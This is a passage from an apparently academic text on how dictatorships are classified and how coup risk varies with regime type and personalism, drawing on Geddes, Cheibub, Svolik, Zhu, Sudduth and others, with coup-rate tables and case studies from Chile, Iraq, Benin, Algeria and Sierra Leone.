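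Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) is a clear case of party rule. The PRI and its forerunners governed from 1929 to 2000, and the party kept control of appointments and the security forces as presidents changed. A president dominated policy as a personalist ruler might, but he had to leave after six years and could never return. He chose his successor from the party's upper ranks, and the party's nominations decided who became a governor or a member of Congress. The army obeyed civilian presidents, and no general held the presidency after 1946. The regime ended in 2000, when an opposition candidate, Vicente Fox, won the July presidential election and the PRI let him take office.

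Uganda under Idi Amin is an equally clear case, although Amin was a soldier who came to power in a coup. In *Military Rule*, Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014) classify him as a military strongman, their term for an officer who rules without restraint from other officers. Amin had many fellow officers murdered. Others held important posts but had little influence on basic decisions, and no party could overrule him. Amin himself is therefore the answer to all three questions.

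According to Geddes and colleagues, most juntas are fairly collegial and chaotic just after they seize power, and a strongman emerges only if one officer gradually pushes the others out of decision-making.

Chile under General Augusto Pinochet is harder to classify. The heads of the army, navy, air force and national police overthrew President Allende in 1973 and formed a junta. The junta kept the power to make laws, so Pinochet needed his colleagues' agreement to legislate. Chile's policymaking therefore looks like that of a military regime.

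Pinochet's regime looks more personalist in its control of appointments. Officers often insist that a general who becomes dictator retire from active duty, so that he has less control over their careers. Pinochet stayed on active duty and controlled army promotions and retirements for 16 years. Geddes and colleagues report that he made the army highly loyal to him within a few years. In 1978 he forced the air force commander, Gustavo Leigh, off the junta.

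In the first months after Chile's 1973 coup, some regional commanders killed suspected leftists while others followed the law and treated prisoners humanely. The junta could not control how commanders treated suspects and feared that the disagreement would split the army, so it moved internal security to a new central agency. Pinochet used that agency to watch the army as well as the opposition.

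Still, other officers could constrain Pinochet. When he lost the October 1988 plebiscite on whether he should remain president, the other members of the junta refused to help him overturn the result. The answers are mixed enough to suggest a military-personalist hybrid, which the simpler scheme counts as military. *How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2018) also lists Chile as a military dictatorship.

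The same book classifies Iraq under Saddam Hussein as a personalist dictatorship, although it had a ruling party. The Ba'ath Party took power in a coup in 1968 and built branches across the country, and Saddam rose through it. Within days of becoming president in July 1979, he had dozens of senior party members arrested and many of them shot. The party went on recruiting members and carrying out policy, but it could no longer restrain him. Saddam gave the most sensitive security posts to relatives and men from his home region, and his son Qusay eventually supervised the Republican Guard. Whether his 24 years in power count as party or personalist rule depends on whether coders require a ruling party to be able to restrain the ruler or only to exist.

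### Rival classifications

José Antonio Cheibub, Jennifer Gandhi and James Vreeland avoid most of these judgements by looking only at the leader's background. In their 2010 dataset, a dictatorship is military if its leader wears or has ever worn a uniform, royal if he is a monarch, and civilian otherwise. They make an exception for service in the Second World War, and they treat men who fought only in an insurgency as civilians. People who apply the rule using a biography of the ruler will usually get the same answer. Saddam is harder to classify because he held the rank of general without ever having been a soldier.

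From 1946 to 2008, Cheibub and his co-authors count 1,737 country-years of military dictatorship, while Geddes and her co-authors count 575. Amin's Uganda is military in Cheibub's scheme but personalist in Geddes's. Cheibub's scheme also classifies Egypt as military from 1952 until Hosni Mubarak's fall in 2011, because every leader in that period had been an officer.

Geddes and colleagues accept that simple rules are better, other things being equal, but argue that a ruler's military background is a poor guide to bargaining in his inner circle. The broad definition suits a study of whether military training makes rulers more warlike. The narrower definition is usually better for studying coups, where it matters more whether other officers share power with the leader and can replace him. Researchers can also combine the datasets. A country-year coded as military under the broad definition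 and personalist under the narrower one had a military strongman.

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), another political scientist, Milan Svolik, objects to classifying regimes by any single label because such labels merge features that vary separately: how far the military takes part in politics, whether parties are legal, and how the legislature and the executive are selected. Syria under the Assads had a ruling party, a powerful officer corps and a family that dominated both. Amin and Saddam both count as personalist rulers, but Amin took power through the army and Saddam through a party. If personalist dictatorships have many coups, the label alone cannot show whether the cause is the ruler's dominance, the weakness of his party or the state of his army.

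Svolik proposes coding each feature separately. The *ARTT Users Manual* (2017) describes a more limited version of this approach, with one code for whether a person or an institution rules and another for whether the rulers are civilian or military. Its dataset covers 91 transitions to democracy in 74 countries from 1970 to 2004. Because it includes only dictatorships that gave way to democracy, researchers cannot use it to calculate coup rates for dictatorships in general. Hybrid categories answer part of Svolik's objection, but only if researchers keep them separate, and most counts of coups by regime type merge them into the main categories.

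### Coup rates by type

In *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, a University of Essex working paper, Zhu (2024) matched Powell and Thyne's 491 coup attempts from 1950 to 2023 to the regime types devised by Geddes and her co-authors, using a dataset that extends those types to later years. The rates in the table are calculated from his counts of coup attempts by regime type.

| Regime type | Country-years | Share of country-years | Coup attempts | Share of attempts | Attempts per 100 country-years | Share that succeeded |
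|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 638 | 5.6% | 110 | 22.4% | 17.2 | 48.2% |
| Personalist | 1,477 | 13.0% | 113 | 23.0% | 7.7 | 44.2% |
| Dominant-party | 2,569 | 22.6% | 82 | 16.7% | 3.2 | 53.7% |
| Monarchy | 1,056 | 9.3% | 25 | 5.1% | 2.4 | 56.0% |
| Democracy | 5,303 | 46.7% | 122 | 24.8% | 2.3 | 51.6% |
| Other | 322 | 2.8% | 39 | 7.9% | 12.1 | 53.8% |
| All | 11,365 | 100% | 491 | 100% | 4.3 | 49.9% |

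If regime type made no difference, each type's share of coup attempts would match its share of country-years. Military regimes' share of coup attempts is about 4.0 times their share of country-years (22.4% against 5.6%). The ratio is about 1.8 for personalist dictatorships and 0.7 for party regimes. Personalist dictatorships therefore have roughly 2.4 times the coup rate of party regimes, which supports the usual claim that they are more prone to coups.

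Military regimes have the highest rate of coup attempts, more than twice that of personalist dictatorships and over five times that of party regimes. On these figures, a military regime faces a coup attempt about every six years, a personalist dictatorship every 13 and a party regime every 31. The common contrast between coup-prone personalist rulers and stable ruling parties leaves out military regimes.

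Party regimes are safe from coups mainly in comparison with other dictatorships. Their coup rate is higher than that of monarchies. It is also higher than that of democracies, even though Zhu's democracies include young ones, where coups are common.

### Why juntas face so many coups

Leaders of military regimes lose office more often than other dictators, and Geddes and colleagues report that other officers carry out most of these removals. Early students of military rule had reasons to expect military leaders to be more secure, because armies train their members to obey and a military government controls most of the weapons.

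The leader of a military regime depends on his colleagues because any officer who commands a few hundred troops might be able to overthrow him. He therefore has to offer them a share of the spoils and of decisions. He can make the offer credible by retiring from active duty and letting other officers run ministries and the security services. In return, they promise to keep him in power. But in armies divided by ethnic or personal rivalries, junta members often cannot control their subordinates, so their promise does little to protect him from a coup by lower-ranking officers who were not part of the bargain.

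The plotters' chance of success, *p*, is high because they already command troops and know the leader's defences. Officers also care about the unity of the army, which discourages coups that might set units against each other but can encourage a coup against a leader who is dividing the officers.

Many coups in military regimes replace the leader and change little else. Of the 40 successful reshuffling coups that *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* lists between 1970 and 2006, 14 took place in Argentina, Bolivia, Ghana, Guatemala, Honduras and Nigeria, all under ruling generals. Officers in these countries used coups partly to change leaders, while Mexico's PRI changed its leaders on a fixed schedule.

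Personalist rulers tend to fare worse when they fall. Geddes and colleagues found that 69 per cent of personalist dictators faced exile, prison or death after losing power, compared with 37 per cent of leaders of party regimes. Military leaders came in between. Force, including coups, uprisings and invasions, ended more than 80 per cent of the personalist regimes that fell, whereas most military regimes that fell ended through elections or rule changes made by insiders. Military regimes can therefore have a high coup rate and still end fairly peacefully.

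### Checking the counts

Zhu's study is a working paper, so it helps to compare his figures with peer-reviewed work. The closest published figures come from Geddes and colleagues, who calculated how often leaders of each regime type lose office each year. They counted every exit except those caused by natural death or foreign invasion, so their rates should be higher than those for successful coups.

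In military regimes, leaders lost office at a rate of about 16 to 20 per cent a year, depending on the source of the leadership data. If other officers carry out more than half of these removals, they should remove leaders at a rate of at least 8 to 10 per cent a year. This is roughly consistent with Zhu's counts, which imply 53 successful coups in 638 country-years, or 8.3 per cent. Zhu's figure is at the low end, as expected, because officers can also force out a president through a junta vote or a private ultimatum, neither of which counts as a coup.

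The published order of the other regime types also matches Zhu's counts. Monarchs lost office at about 5 per cent a year and leaders of party regimes slightly more often, while Zhu's counts give successful coup rates of 1.3 per cent for monarchies and 1.7 per cent for party regimes. The published rates strongly support the high rank of military regimes. They give weaker support to the 2.4 ratio between personalist and party regimes, because they combine coups with lost elections, uprisings and resignations.

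Some of the attempts against personalist rulers may also have been staged. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* marks an attempt as possibly staged if the ruler is the only source of evidence and his opponents accuse him of inventing it to get rid of rivals. Personalist rulers control the security services and the press, so they can probably stage an attempt more easily than a leader who has to persuade a party or a junta. Staged attempts would inflate the rate of recorded attempts against personalist rulers and lower the share that succeed. That share is lowest for personalist rulers, but the gap is small enough to be due to chance.

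The classification can add to the problem because the dataset gives each regime one label for its whole life. One sign of personalist rule is that the ruler has jailed or killed other officers, which rulers often do after a failed coup. A purge that follows a coup attempt can therefore help to get the attempt itself counted under personalist rule. This is a milder form of the circularity that Vreeland found in the Polity scale. Measuring the degree of personalism each year would reduce it.

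### What happens when hybrids move

Zhu follows the simpler grouping, so his party and military categories include regimes with strong personal rulers. Paraguay under Alfredo Stroessner combined all three types. He was a general, he ruled through the Colorado Party, and he dominated both the party and the army for over 30 years. A fellow general overthrew him in February 1989. This grouping counts the coup as one against a party regime, although many people would call Stroessner a personalist dictator.

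The effect on coup rates of moving hybrid regimes to the personalist category depends on how many coups those regimes had. The table below starts from Zhu's totals, but the numbers moved are invented.

| Grouping | Military | Party | Personalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu's grouping | 17.2 | 3.2 | 7.7 |
| Move 500 party-personalist years with 30 attempts | 17.2 | 2.5 | 7.2 |
| Move 500 party-personalist years with 10 attempts | 17.2 | 3.5 | 6.2 |
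| Move 200 military-personalist years with 20 attempts | 20.5 | 3.2 | 7.9 |
| Move 200 military-personalist years with 44 attempts | 15.1 | 3.2 | 9.4 |

All rates are coup attempts per 100 country-years. The ratio between the personalist and party rates depends a good deal on how the hybrids are classified. In the second row, the hybrids have more coups than other party regimes but fewer than pure personalist ones, so counting them as personalist instead lowers both rates and raises the ratio from 2.4 to 2.9. If the hybrids are unusually stable, as in the third row, the ratio falls to 1.8.

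The order of the three types is harder to change. Even if the 500 party-personalist years contained no attempts, the personalist rate would be 5.7 and the party rate 4.0. For military regimes to fall below personalist ones, the 200 military-personalist years would have to contain at least 64 attempts, or nearly one every three years. The military rate would still be the highest, at 15.5, if all the governments in the "other" category, which include provisional ones, counted as military.

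Using Cheibub et al.'s definition would have a larger effect, because it adds 1,162 country-years to the 575 in the narrower category. If the original 575 kept their rate of 17.2 and the added years had the personalist rate, the combined rate would be about 10.8. Including long-lived governments like Egypt's would probably lower it further. Two researchers using the same list of coups can therefore disagree substantially about how coup-prone military rule is.

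### Why success rates are so similar

Coup attempt rates differ more than sevenfold between democracies and military regimes, but about half of attempts succeed in every regime type. Zhu attributes the similar success rates to plotters dropping schemes that look likely to fail, so a weak regime faces more attempts but not necessarily a higher share of successes.

He adds that a plotter's gain from winning, *B*, and loss from failing, *C*, are so hard to measure that one can treat them as equal. The plotter's condition then becomes *p* > 1/2. The equality is more a convenient assumption than a finding, and the near-even success rate does not confirm it.

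The stakes of a coup attempt probably also differ between regimes. Attempts against personalist rulers succeed slightly less often than others, although plotters who expect to be executed if they fail should wait for better odds and so succeed more often. Fear of a purge may cancel out the fear of execution, because an officer who is already in danger loses less by acting. The differences in success rates may also be due to chance, which would typically move the rate by around five percentage points in either direction in a group of about 110 attempts.

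Selection also creates a statistical problem. Officers may know of discontent in an important garrison that researchers cannot observe. Such discontent would make them more likely to attempt a coup and more likely to succeed. An analysis of attempted coups alone would then compare plots that were unusually likely to succeed, and might misjudge how regime type affects success.

Zhu deals with this by estimating two equations together. The first covers whether a coup attempt occurs in a country-year, and the second whether it succeeds:

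attempt if *a* + *R*₁ + *X*₁ + *u*₁ > 0

success if *b* + *R*₂ + *X*₂ + *u*₂ > 0

Here *a* and *b* are constants, *R* is the effect of the regime type, *X* is the set of measured controls, such as income, growth and political violence, and *u* is everything the researcher cannot observe. The second equation applies only where an attempt took place. The model assumes that the unobserved factors follow a normal distribution and estimates the correlation between *u*₁ and *u*₂. A positive correlation means that unobserved factors that encourage attempts, such as the discontented garrison, also help them succeed.

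To separate the equations for coup attempts and coup outcomes, Zhu includes the number of previous coups only in the first. He assumes that past coups may make a new attempt more likely but don't directly affect its outcome. This assumption is open to question because officers can learn from earlier coups, and a history of coups may leave an army divided.

Zhu estimated two versions of the model on 9,606 country-years from 1950 to 2019, with party regimes as the baseline. In the first, military and personalist regimes are both significantly more likely to face a coup attempt, with probit coefficients of 0.631 and 0.263 respectively. The change in probability that these coefficients imply depends on the starting risk. If a party regime has a 3 per cent chance of a coup attempt in a given year, an otherwise similar personalist regime has a chance of about 5.3 per cent and a military regime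 about 10.6 per cent.

The second version adds the number of years since the last coup. The personalist coefficient falls to 0.091 (standard error 0.074) and is no longer statistically significant. The military coefficient falls to 0.302 but remains significant. From the same 3 per cent starting point, the chances rise to about 3.7 per cent for the personalist regime and 5.7 per cent for the military one. In this version, no regime type has a significant effect on whether an attempt succeeds. This is consistent with Zhu's argument about selection, although a test on so few coups could miss moderate differences.

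Zhu does not mention the change in the discussion and describes the military and personalist coefficients as significant throughout. Zhu also reports that previous coups have a negative effect, but the published table shows a positive one, so the text may refer to an earlier version of the model. The table supports a firm conclusion about military regimes and a weaker one about personalist dictatorships, whose extra risk is hard to separate from a recent history of coups. That history might reflect older problems in the country that would produce coups under any ruler. It might also include coups that personalist rule provoked, in which case controlling for past coups removes part of the effect Zhu set out to measure.

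## Personalist rule as a matter of degree

Geddes and colleagues add a yearly measure of personalism in *How Dictatorships Work* because a single label covers a regime's whole life. Personalism is the degree to which a leader has taken power from the ruling coalition. It can rise or fall within any regime, including a junta or a party regime. Researchers can use the measure to study whether the same government becomes more or less likely to face a coup as its leader grows stronger.

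### The personalism index

The index combines eight indicators, which coders record for each leader in each year. Four concern the security forces, and four concern the ruling party and high office.

| Security forces | Party and high office |
|---|---|
| The leader personally controls the security apparatus | Access to high office depends on personal loyalty to him |
| He promotes loyal officers or those from his own group, or forces others to retire | He created a new support party after taking power |
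| He creates a paramilitary unit, presidential guard or other force loyal to himself | He controls appointments to the party's executive committee |
| He imprisons or kills officers from other groups without a fair trial | The party has no executive committee, or the committee merely approves his decisions |

According to Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, in *Personalism in Dictatorships*, a two-parameter item response model turns these answers into one score. Such models are common in educational testing, where they estimate a pupil's ability from right and wrong answers. Here the model estimates a leader's personalism from the steps he has taken. For each indicator, the chance of a yes is:

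*P*(yes) = 1/(1 + exp[−*w*(*θ* − *d*)])

*θ* is the leader's underlying personalism, which nobody can observe directly. *d* is the level of personalism at which yes and no are equally likely, and *w* measures how sharply the indicator separates leaders above that level from those below it. If *d* is 1 and *w* is 2 for the killing or jailing of officers, the chance of a yes is 12 per cent for a leader whose *θ* is 0, 50 per cent for a leader at 1, and 88 per cent for a leader at 2. The model estimates all these quantities together from the full set of answers. The final score runs from 0 to 1.

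In such a model, a yes answer raises the score in proportion to *w*. Jailing officers counts for more if leaders who do it also tend to take the other steps; rarity alone does not give it more weight. Researchers therefore don't have to decide in advance how many loyalty-based promotions equal one purge.

A leader who scores 0.6 is more personalist than one who scores 0.3, but not in any clear sense twice as personalist. The model also assumes that all eight indicators reflect a single quality, so a leader who dominates his party but not his army can receive the same score as one who dominates his army but not his party. That difference may be important for the study of coups.

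Mathieu Kérékou of Benin shows how fast a score can change. He took power in October 1972 at the head of a junta whose young officers divided the ministries among themselves, and at the end of 1974 his score was only 0.23. In January 1975 one of those officers, Captain Janvier Assogba, led part of an elite army unit against him and failed. In June Kérékou purged another, the popular interior minister Michel Aikpé, whom soldiers shot. In November Kérékou founded a party, made it the only legal one and became its head. He also purged older southern officers, promoted fellow northerners, and built up a presidential guard trained by North Korea. By the end of the year his score was 0.65. He had been the leader throughout, but his colleagues had lost most of their power to restrain him.

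### The steps leaders take

Escribà-Folch and Timoneda used the separate indicators to trace how 466 dictators gathered power between 1950 and 2010. Ninety-three took none of the eight steps. In dealing with the army, leaders most often started by promoting loyal officers. A total of 139 began with this step alone, 84 per cent of them in their first year. Another 42 began by taking personal control of the security apparatus. Only seven began with a purge alone, and they lasted 3.7 years on average, compared with 8.8 years for all dictators.

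The 29 leaders who purged officers as a second step did so about six years after the first and lasted 16 years on average. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda conclude that purges have been more effective as a later step. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of waiting, because a leader who lost power in his third year never had the chance to purge in his seventh. Also, only seven leaders purged early, which is too few to support much of a conclusion. Still, the sequence makes sense because a ruler who has already put loyal officers in command has less to fear from the colleagues he dismisses.

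### Motive and means

As a leader concentrates power, the people around him have more reason to attempt a coup but are less likely to succeed. They have more to fear because nobody can stop him from dismissing, jailing or killing them. Once he stops convening the ruling council, or chooses its members himself, they also lose the lawful remedies of voting him out or waiting for his term to end. A coup may then be the only way to protect themselves. It is less likely to succeed because he also chooses the garrison commanders and builds armed units that answer to him.

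The risk of a coup is greatest when a leader has given his colleagues a reason to remove him and they still have the means to do it. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, gives the example of Pakistan in October 1999. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif chose to dismiss the army chief, General Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was out of the country and could not easily respond. But Musharraf's supporters refused to obey his replacement, and within 17 hours the army had taken the main state buildings and arrested Sharif. Sharif was an elected leader, but a dictator who dismisses a powerful general takes the same risk.

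The plotter's calculation from the start can include both effects. As before, *p* is the chance that a coup succeeds, *B* the gain from success and *C* the loss from failure. Let *q* be the chance that the ruler purges an officer who stays loyal, and *L* what the officer would lose in a purge. Loyalty then costs him *qL* on average, and he should attempt a coup if:

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* > −*qL*

This is the same as *p* > (*C* − *qL*)/(*B* + *C*). The colonel in the earlier example had a *B* of 100 and a *C* of 150. Suppose he would lose 100 in a purge.

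The table shows how this colonel's situation changes as the ruler becomes more personalist. The numbers are invented, based on the assumption that fear spreads quickly at first, while the ruler takes longer to replace the commanders who could overthrow him.

| Personalism score | Chance of a purge if he stays loyal (*q*) | Chance of success he needs | Chance of success he has (*p*) | Share of similar officers who would act |
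|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 58% | 55% | 38% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 50% | 53% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 42% | 48% | 73% |
| 0.7 | 55% | 38% | 35% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 60% | 36% | 15% | 2% |

At a score of 0.1, the colonel is fairly safe and waits. At 0.3 and 0.5, his chance of success is lower, but the minimum chance he would accept has fallen further, so he acts. At 0.7, he is more frightened than at lower scores, but his chance of success is too low for him to act. The shares in the last column assume that officers' estimates of success vary around the colonel's with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. These shares are not coup rates, because most officers command too few troops or never find partners.

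The winner of a coup against a personalist ruler may inherit all his powers, so the prize, *B*, could rise as well. This would not change the result at the highest scores. If *B* rose to 150 at a score of 0.9, the colonel would need a 30 per cent chance of success, still twice the chance he has.

The rise in coup risk at intermediate levels of personalist rule depends on the order in which the ruler acts. Suppose he quietly replaces the key commanders first, which cuts the colonel's chance of success to 40 per cent while the chance of a purge is still 5 per cent. The colonel would need a 58 per cent chance of success to attempt a coup, so he does nothing. When the ruler later raises the chance of a purge to 45 per cent, the colonel needs only 42 per cent, but that is still more than he has. A ruler who follows this order could become a dictator without going through a dangerous period. If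 he starts by threatening everyone, his officers have the strongest motive for a coup while their chance of success is still high.

### When rulers purge

Rulers presumably understand this danger and choose their moment. Sudduth argues that they purge officers when the officers are temporarily weak, and not, as many scholars had assumed, when the threat of a coup is greatest. Her model has two periods. In the first, the ruler decides how severely to purge, and the officers decide whether to attempt a coup at once, with a chance of success *p*₁. If they wait, their chance in the second period is *p*₂/(1 + *c*), where *c* is the severity of the purge and *p*₂ is what their chance would have been without one. They will tolerate the purge as long as waiting leaves them no worse off:

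*p*₂/(1 + *c*) ≥ *p*₁, or *c* ≤ *p*₂/*p*₁ − 1

Suppose that a coup has a 20 per cent chance of success now and would have a 50 per cent chance later. The ruler can choose a purge with a severity of up to 1.5, which reduces the later chance to 20 per cent. If a coup has a 40 per cent chance now, the maximum severity is 0.25, and the later chance falls only to 40 per cent. When the officers are stronger now than they expect to be later, they will attempt a coup even without a purge, so the ruler gains nothing from purging them.

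A purge benefits the ruler because weaker officers will accept a smaller share of the state's resources. In the second period he has to offer them only what they could expect to gain from a coup. If a successful coup gave them 80 per cent of the state's resources, with the rest lost in the fighting, lowering their chance of success from 50 to 20 per cent would save him 24 per cent of the state's resources. He purges if he would lose less than that by doing so.

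The model assumes that a purge takes time to work, because dismissed officers keep their followers for a while, as Musharraf did. A ruler who can kill most of his rivals at once does not face this delay. Sudduth considers such cases rare and argues that a ruler who can do this has already consolidated his power.

To test the argument, Sudduth collected news reports of purges under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. Leaders purged military officers in 320 of 3,200 leader-years. The main test concerns rulers who came to power in a coup. A successful coup has just shown that enough armed men support the new ruler, so other officers expect a second coup to fail. As alliances shift, officers can infer less from the first coup about who would support him now.

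The results fit this account. For roughly their first three years, rulers who had taken power in a coup were less likely than other rulers to be ousted in one. They were also more likely to purge the military for roughly their first six years. These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that new coup leaders purge because they are in unusual danger. The purges do not simply reflect revenge either, because Sudduth excluded the punishment of officers who had opposed the new ruler during the coup.

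In Sudan, Gaafar Nimeiry took power in a coup in 1969 and later dismissed three officers who had helped him. One of them, Major Hashem el-Atta, attempted a coup in 1971. Loyal troops defeated it within days, and Nimeiry had the leaders executed. Sudduth's argument implies only that a coup is less likely to succeed in a safe period, so a purge during one may still provoke a coup.

In a second test, purges were more common in years when the estimated risk of a successful coup was below the country's usual level, and rulers also purged higher-ranking officers in those years. This test is only partly independent of the first, because the risk estimates depend partly on how a ruler came to power and how long he had been there, which were the factors in the first test.

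If Sudduth is right that rulers carry out purges in relatively safe years, a simple comparison of years with and without purges could be misleading. A low number of coups after purges would not prove that the purges prevented them.

### Coup-proofing and personal loyalty

Purges are one form of coup-proofing, the measures a leader takes to make a coup harder to organize. Rulers need such measures because the soldiers who protect them can also remove them. In 1958 Iraq's monarchy ordered troops towards Jordan to support the Jordanian king, but the troops marched on Baghdad instead, overthrew the monarchy and killed the royal family.

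Rulers often respond by setting up rival armed forces, such as presidential guards and militarized police, outside the army's chain of command. Coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who do this, according to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état*, which discusses a 2020 book by the political scientist Erica De Bruin. Plotters tend to drop plans they expect to fail, so a lower success rate suggests that some underestimate these forces or think waiting would be worse.

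Rulers can also recruit soldiers abroad. In *The dictator's legionnaires*, Mehrl and Escribà-Folch (2023) argue that foreign recruits appeal to personalist rulers and hinder coups. Foreign soldiers usually have few ties to local officers and may lose their positions if the ruler falls.

Chin, Song and Wright (2022), in *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships*, reserve the term "personalization" of the security forces for changes in who commands them, such as the promotion of relatives, members of the ruler's ethnic group or other personal loyalists. Dividing the forces is not enough. After the 1991 Gulf War, for example, Saddam Hussein created the Special Republican Guard and filled it with Sunnis, members of loyal tribes and men from Tikrit, his home area. He gave it better equipment and training than the regular army. Its members could expect to lose these privileges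 under any successor, so they had good reason to defend him.

Such appointments also affect soldiers whom the ruler has not favoured. If everyone knows that several units will fight for the ruler, a plotter expects fewer people to join him, and the people he approaches expect the same. The ruler can then strengthen his forces against protesters or rebels with less danger to himself.

Song (2022), in *Dictators, personalized security forces, and coups*, used a measure of personalization that covers the security forces but not the party. He found that personalization lowers coup risk in dictatorships, but that the effect disappears after the dictator leaves office. Song argues that personalization ties the fate of senior security officials to the leader's and gives the leader better information about them than they have about him.

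The lower coup risk associated with personalized forces disappears once the dictator is gone, so it seems to depend on loyalty to one man. If such forces were simply more common in stable countries, the risk might be expected to stay low after he left. The evidence is not conclusive, because a change of leader can be dangerous for other reasons, and because a ruler may personalize his forces when he is already fairly safe, as with purges.

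Song's result concerns the effect of personalization once it is in place. Building a personal force may be more dangerous. Drawing on Song's work, Chin and colleagues note that it raises coup risk in the short term, because officers who expect to lose their posts may act first. This is especially difficult for a ruler who inherits a united group of officers, since an attack on one may turn the others against him.

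Inkstick's *Civil Workshopping Part II* suggests that coup-proofing can also lead to rebellion, because opponents whom a personalist ruler keeps out of the capital and senior posts may prepare one instead of a coup. Baturo and Olar (2026) argue that routine dismissals reduce the power of elites but harm the ruler's chances of survival by increasing conflict and uncertainty inside the regime. This is compatible with Sudduth's argument, which concerns a well-timed purge rather than routine dismissals.

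### From reshuffling coups to assassination

The kind of coup that insiders attempt also depends on how much power the ruler has taken from them. *Reshaping the Threat Environment* (2022), by John Chin, Abel Escribà-Folch, Wonjun Song and Joseph Wright, examines this in autocracies from 1946 to 2010. According to Poliscidata's summary, *Personalized Autocracies Force Elites Into Deadlier Tactics*, reshuffling coups are typical at low levels of personalism. At middle levels, elites turn to regime-change coups, which remove the ruling coalition as well as the leader. At the highest levels, they rely increasingly on assassination.

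The sequence is what one would expect if each step towards personal rule changes who can act against the leader. In a collegial junta, the leader's colleagues hold most of the important posts, so they can replace him and keep their positions, as Argentina's generals did in 1970 and 1971. Once he has filled those posts with loyalists, removing him alone would leave them in command, so plotters need a larger conspiracy to remove them too. When he controls nearly all the armed units and watches the rest, a large conspiracy is too likely to be discovered, but a few people may still get close enough to kill him.

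Rafael Trujillo had dominated the Dominican Republic for three decades when gunmen ambushed and killed him in his car in May 1961. Some of the conspirators came from his own circle. They expected the armed forces minister, General José Román, to take control after the killing, but he hesitated, and they could not take over the government without commanders who were willing to act. Trujillo's son and the secret police then caught and killed most of the conspirators.

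The sequence shows which threat is typical at each level of personalism, but the total number of coups could follow more than one pattern. Suppose that every 100 country-years bring six attempted reshuffling coups and one attempted regime-change coup at low personalism, two and four at the middle level, and one of each at the highest. The total then falls from seven to six to two. If there were only three reshuffling attempts at low personalism, the total would rise from four to six before falling to two. The three stages therefore don't confirm the rise and fall in the colonel's table.

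A highly personalist ruler may appear secure in coup statistics while his own circle remains a danger to him. Most coup lists leave out cases where a lone bodyguard kills the ruler and nobody tries to take power.

### When coups create personalist rulers

Personalism can be a result of coups as well as a possible cause of them. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda describe failed coups as one of the few events that scholars have shown to shift power towards a ruler. With John Chin, they examined this shift more closely, using 139 failed coups and data on dictatorships in 114 countries from 1946 to 2010.

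In a year without a coup attempt, a dictator's personalism score rose by 0.009 on average. When he survived an attempt, it rose by an average of 0.06. The pattern was similar in a statistical model that compares each leader with himself at other times and controls for oil income, military spending and economic conditions. Predicted personalism fell slightly before the attempt, then rose from 0.366 to 0.497 within two years, an increase of 36 per cent. The long-run effect was weaker and at best marginally significant.

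A failed coup gives the ruler a reason and an opportunity to take more power. It shows him that the existing arrangements do not protect him and reveals which officers are disloyal. The remaining insiders are less able to threaten him, because the most willing plotters have already tried and lost. Some may support his new powers, since they would have lost their own posts if a rival faction had won.

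Part of the rise in the index after a failed coup could be automatic, because rulers jail or shoot the plotters and purges are one of the eight indicators. But the effect remained when purges were removed from the security part of the index. It was strongest in the security forces, where rulers installed loyal commanders and created new units. The effect on control of the party was weaker and not statistically significant.

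Personalism did not rise sharply after failed assassination attempts or the outbreak of civil war, as would be expected if rulers used any violent threat as an excuse to take more power. This supports the argument about information, because neither event usually forces senior officers to show which side they are on.

The study also estimates what would have happened without the failed coup. It compares 23 leaders who survived a coup attempt with a group of 39 leaders who had faced only successful coups, weighted so that the two groups' earlier scores followed a similar path. A year after the attempt, the survivors scored 0.06 higher. The comparison assumes that whether a coup succeeds is partly luck, which is reasonable in many cases. But a ruler who defeats a coup may have been stronger all along than one who falls to it, and might have gathered more power anyway.

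Siaka Stevens of Sierra Leone is the most striking case. In March 1971 Brigadier John Bangura, the army commander, tried to overthrow him and nearly succeeded. Within days, Stevens signed a defence pact with Guinea and brought in some of its troops to protect him. He paid his remaining soldiers to accept the foreigners and their own disarmament. He then put a fellow member of the Limba ethnic group in charge of the army, proposed a new paramilitary force and made himself executive president. His personalism score rose from 0.25 to 0.59, and he stayed in power until he retired in 1985. By contrast, Vladimir Putin's score rose only from 0.54 to 0.61 over a decade in which he faced no coup attempt.

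In Algeria, personal rule was both a cause and a result of the 1967 coup attempt. Houari Boumédiène came to power in 1965 as head of a council of 26 members, most of them officers. By mid-1967 a faction under Colonel Tahar Zbiri had a majority on the council, so Boumédiène stopped convening it and made decisions in his cabinet. On 10 December he dismissed or reassigned five council members. Four days later Zbiri sent tanks towards the capital, but loyal police and air force units stopped them. Boumédiène then abolished the general staff and took personal command of the armed forces, and his personalism score rose from 0.43 to 0.59.

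The Algerian case also shows a weakness in the statistics. Researchers know the month of each coup attempt but have only one personalism score per year. The dismissals that provoked Zbiri and the measures that followed his defeat can therefore appear as a single rise after the coup attempt. Some of the increase that researchers attribute to failed coups may have begun shortly before them.

Powell and Thyne, by contrast, have argued that a ruler frightened by a failed coup may liberalize to remove the grievances behind it. Later work on African cases suggests that some apparent examples were coincidences. It is also possible that a few rulers liberalize while most tighten their control.

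### What "coup-prone" can mean

Personalist dictatorships face coup attempts at more than twice the rate of party regimes. This difference in averages does not mean that a dictator raises his own risk each time he gains power over his colleagues. Suppose a ruler faces 18 coup attempts per 100 country-years during the five years he spends pushing his colleagues aside, and four per 100 during the next 15 years. His average over the 20 years is 7.5, close to the observed rate for personalist regimes, but for the last 15 years he is almost as safe as the leader of a typical party regime.

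The evidence best fits the view that rulers are in danger while they take power from colleagues who still command troops, but can be fairly safe once they have it. Song's findings most directly support the claim about later safety. The claim about the earlier danger rests more on reasoning and on cases such as Algeria, because rulers who time the move well may not face a coup attempt.

The link between personalism and past coups also makes it harder to tell from the averages whether personalism causes coups. If failed coups produce personalist rulers, countries with a history of coups will have more such rulers even if personalism never provokes a coup. This may partly explain why Zhu's estimate of the extra risk under personalist rule shrank when he allowed for the time since the last coup.

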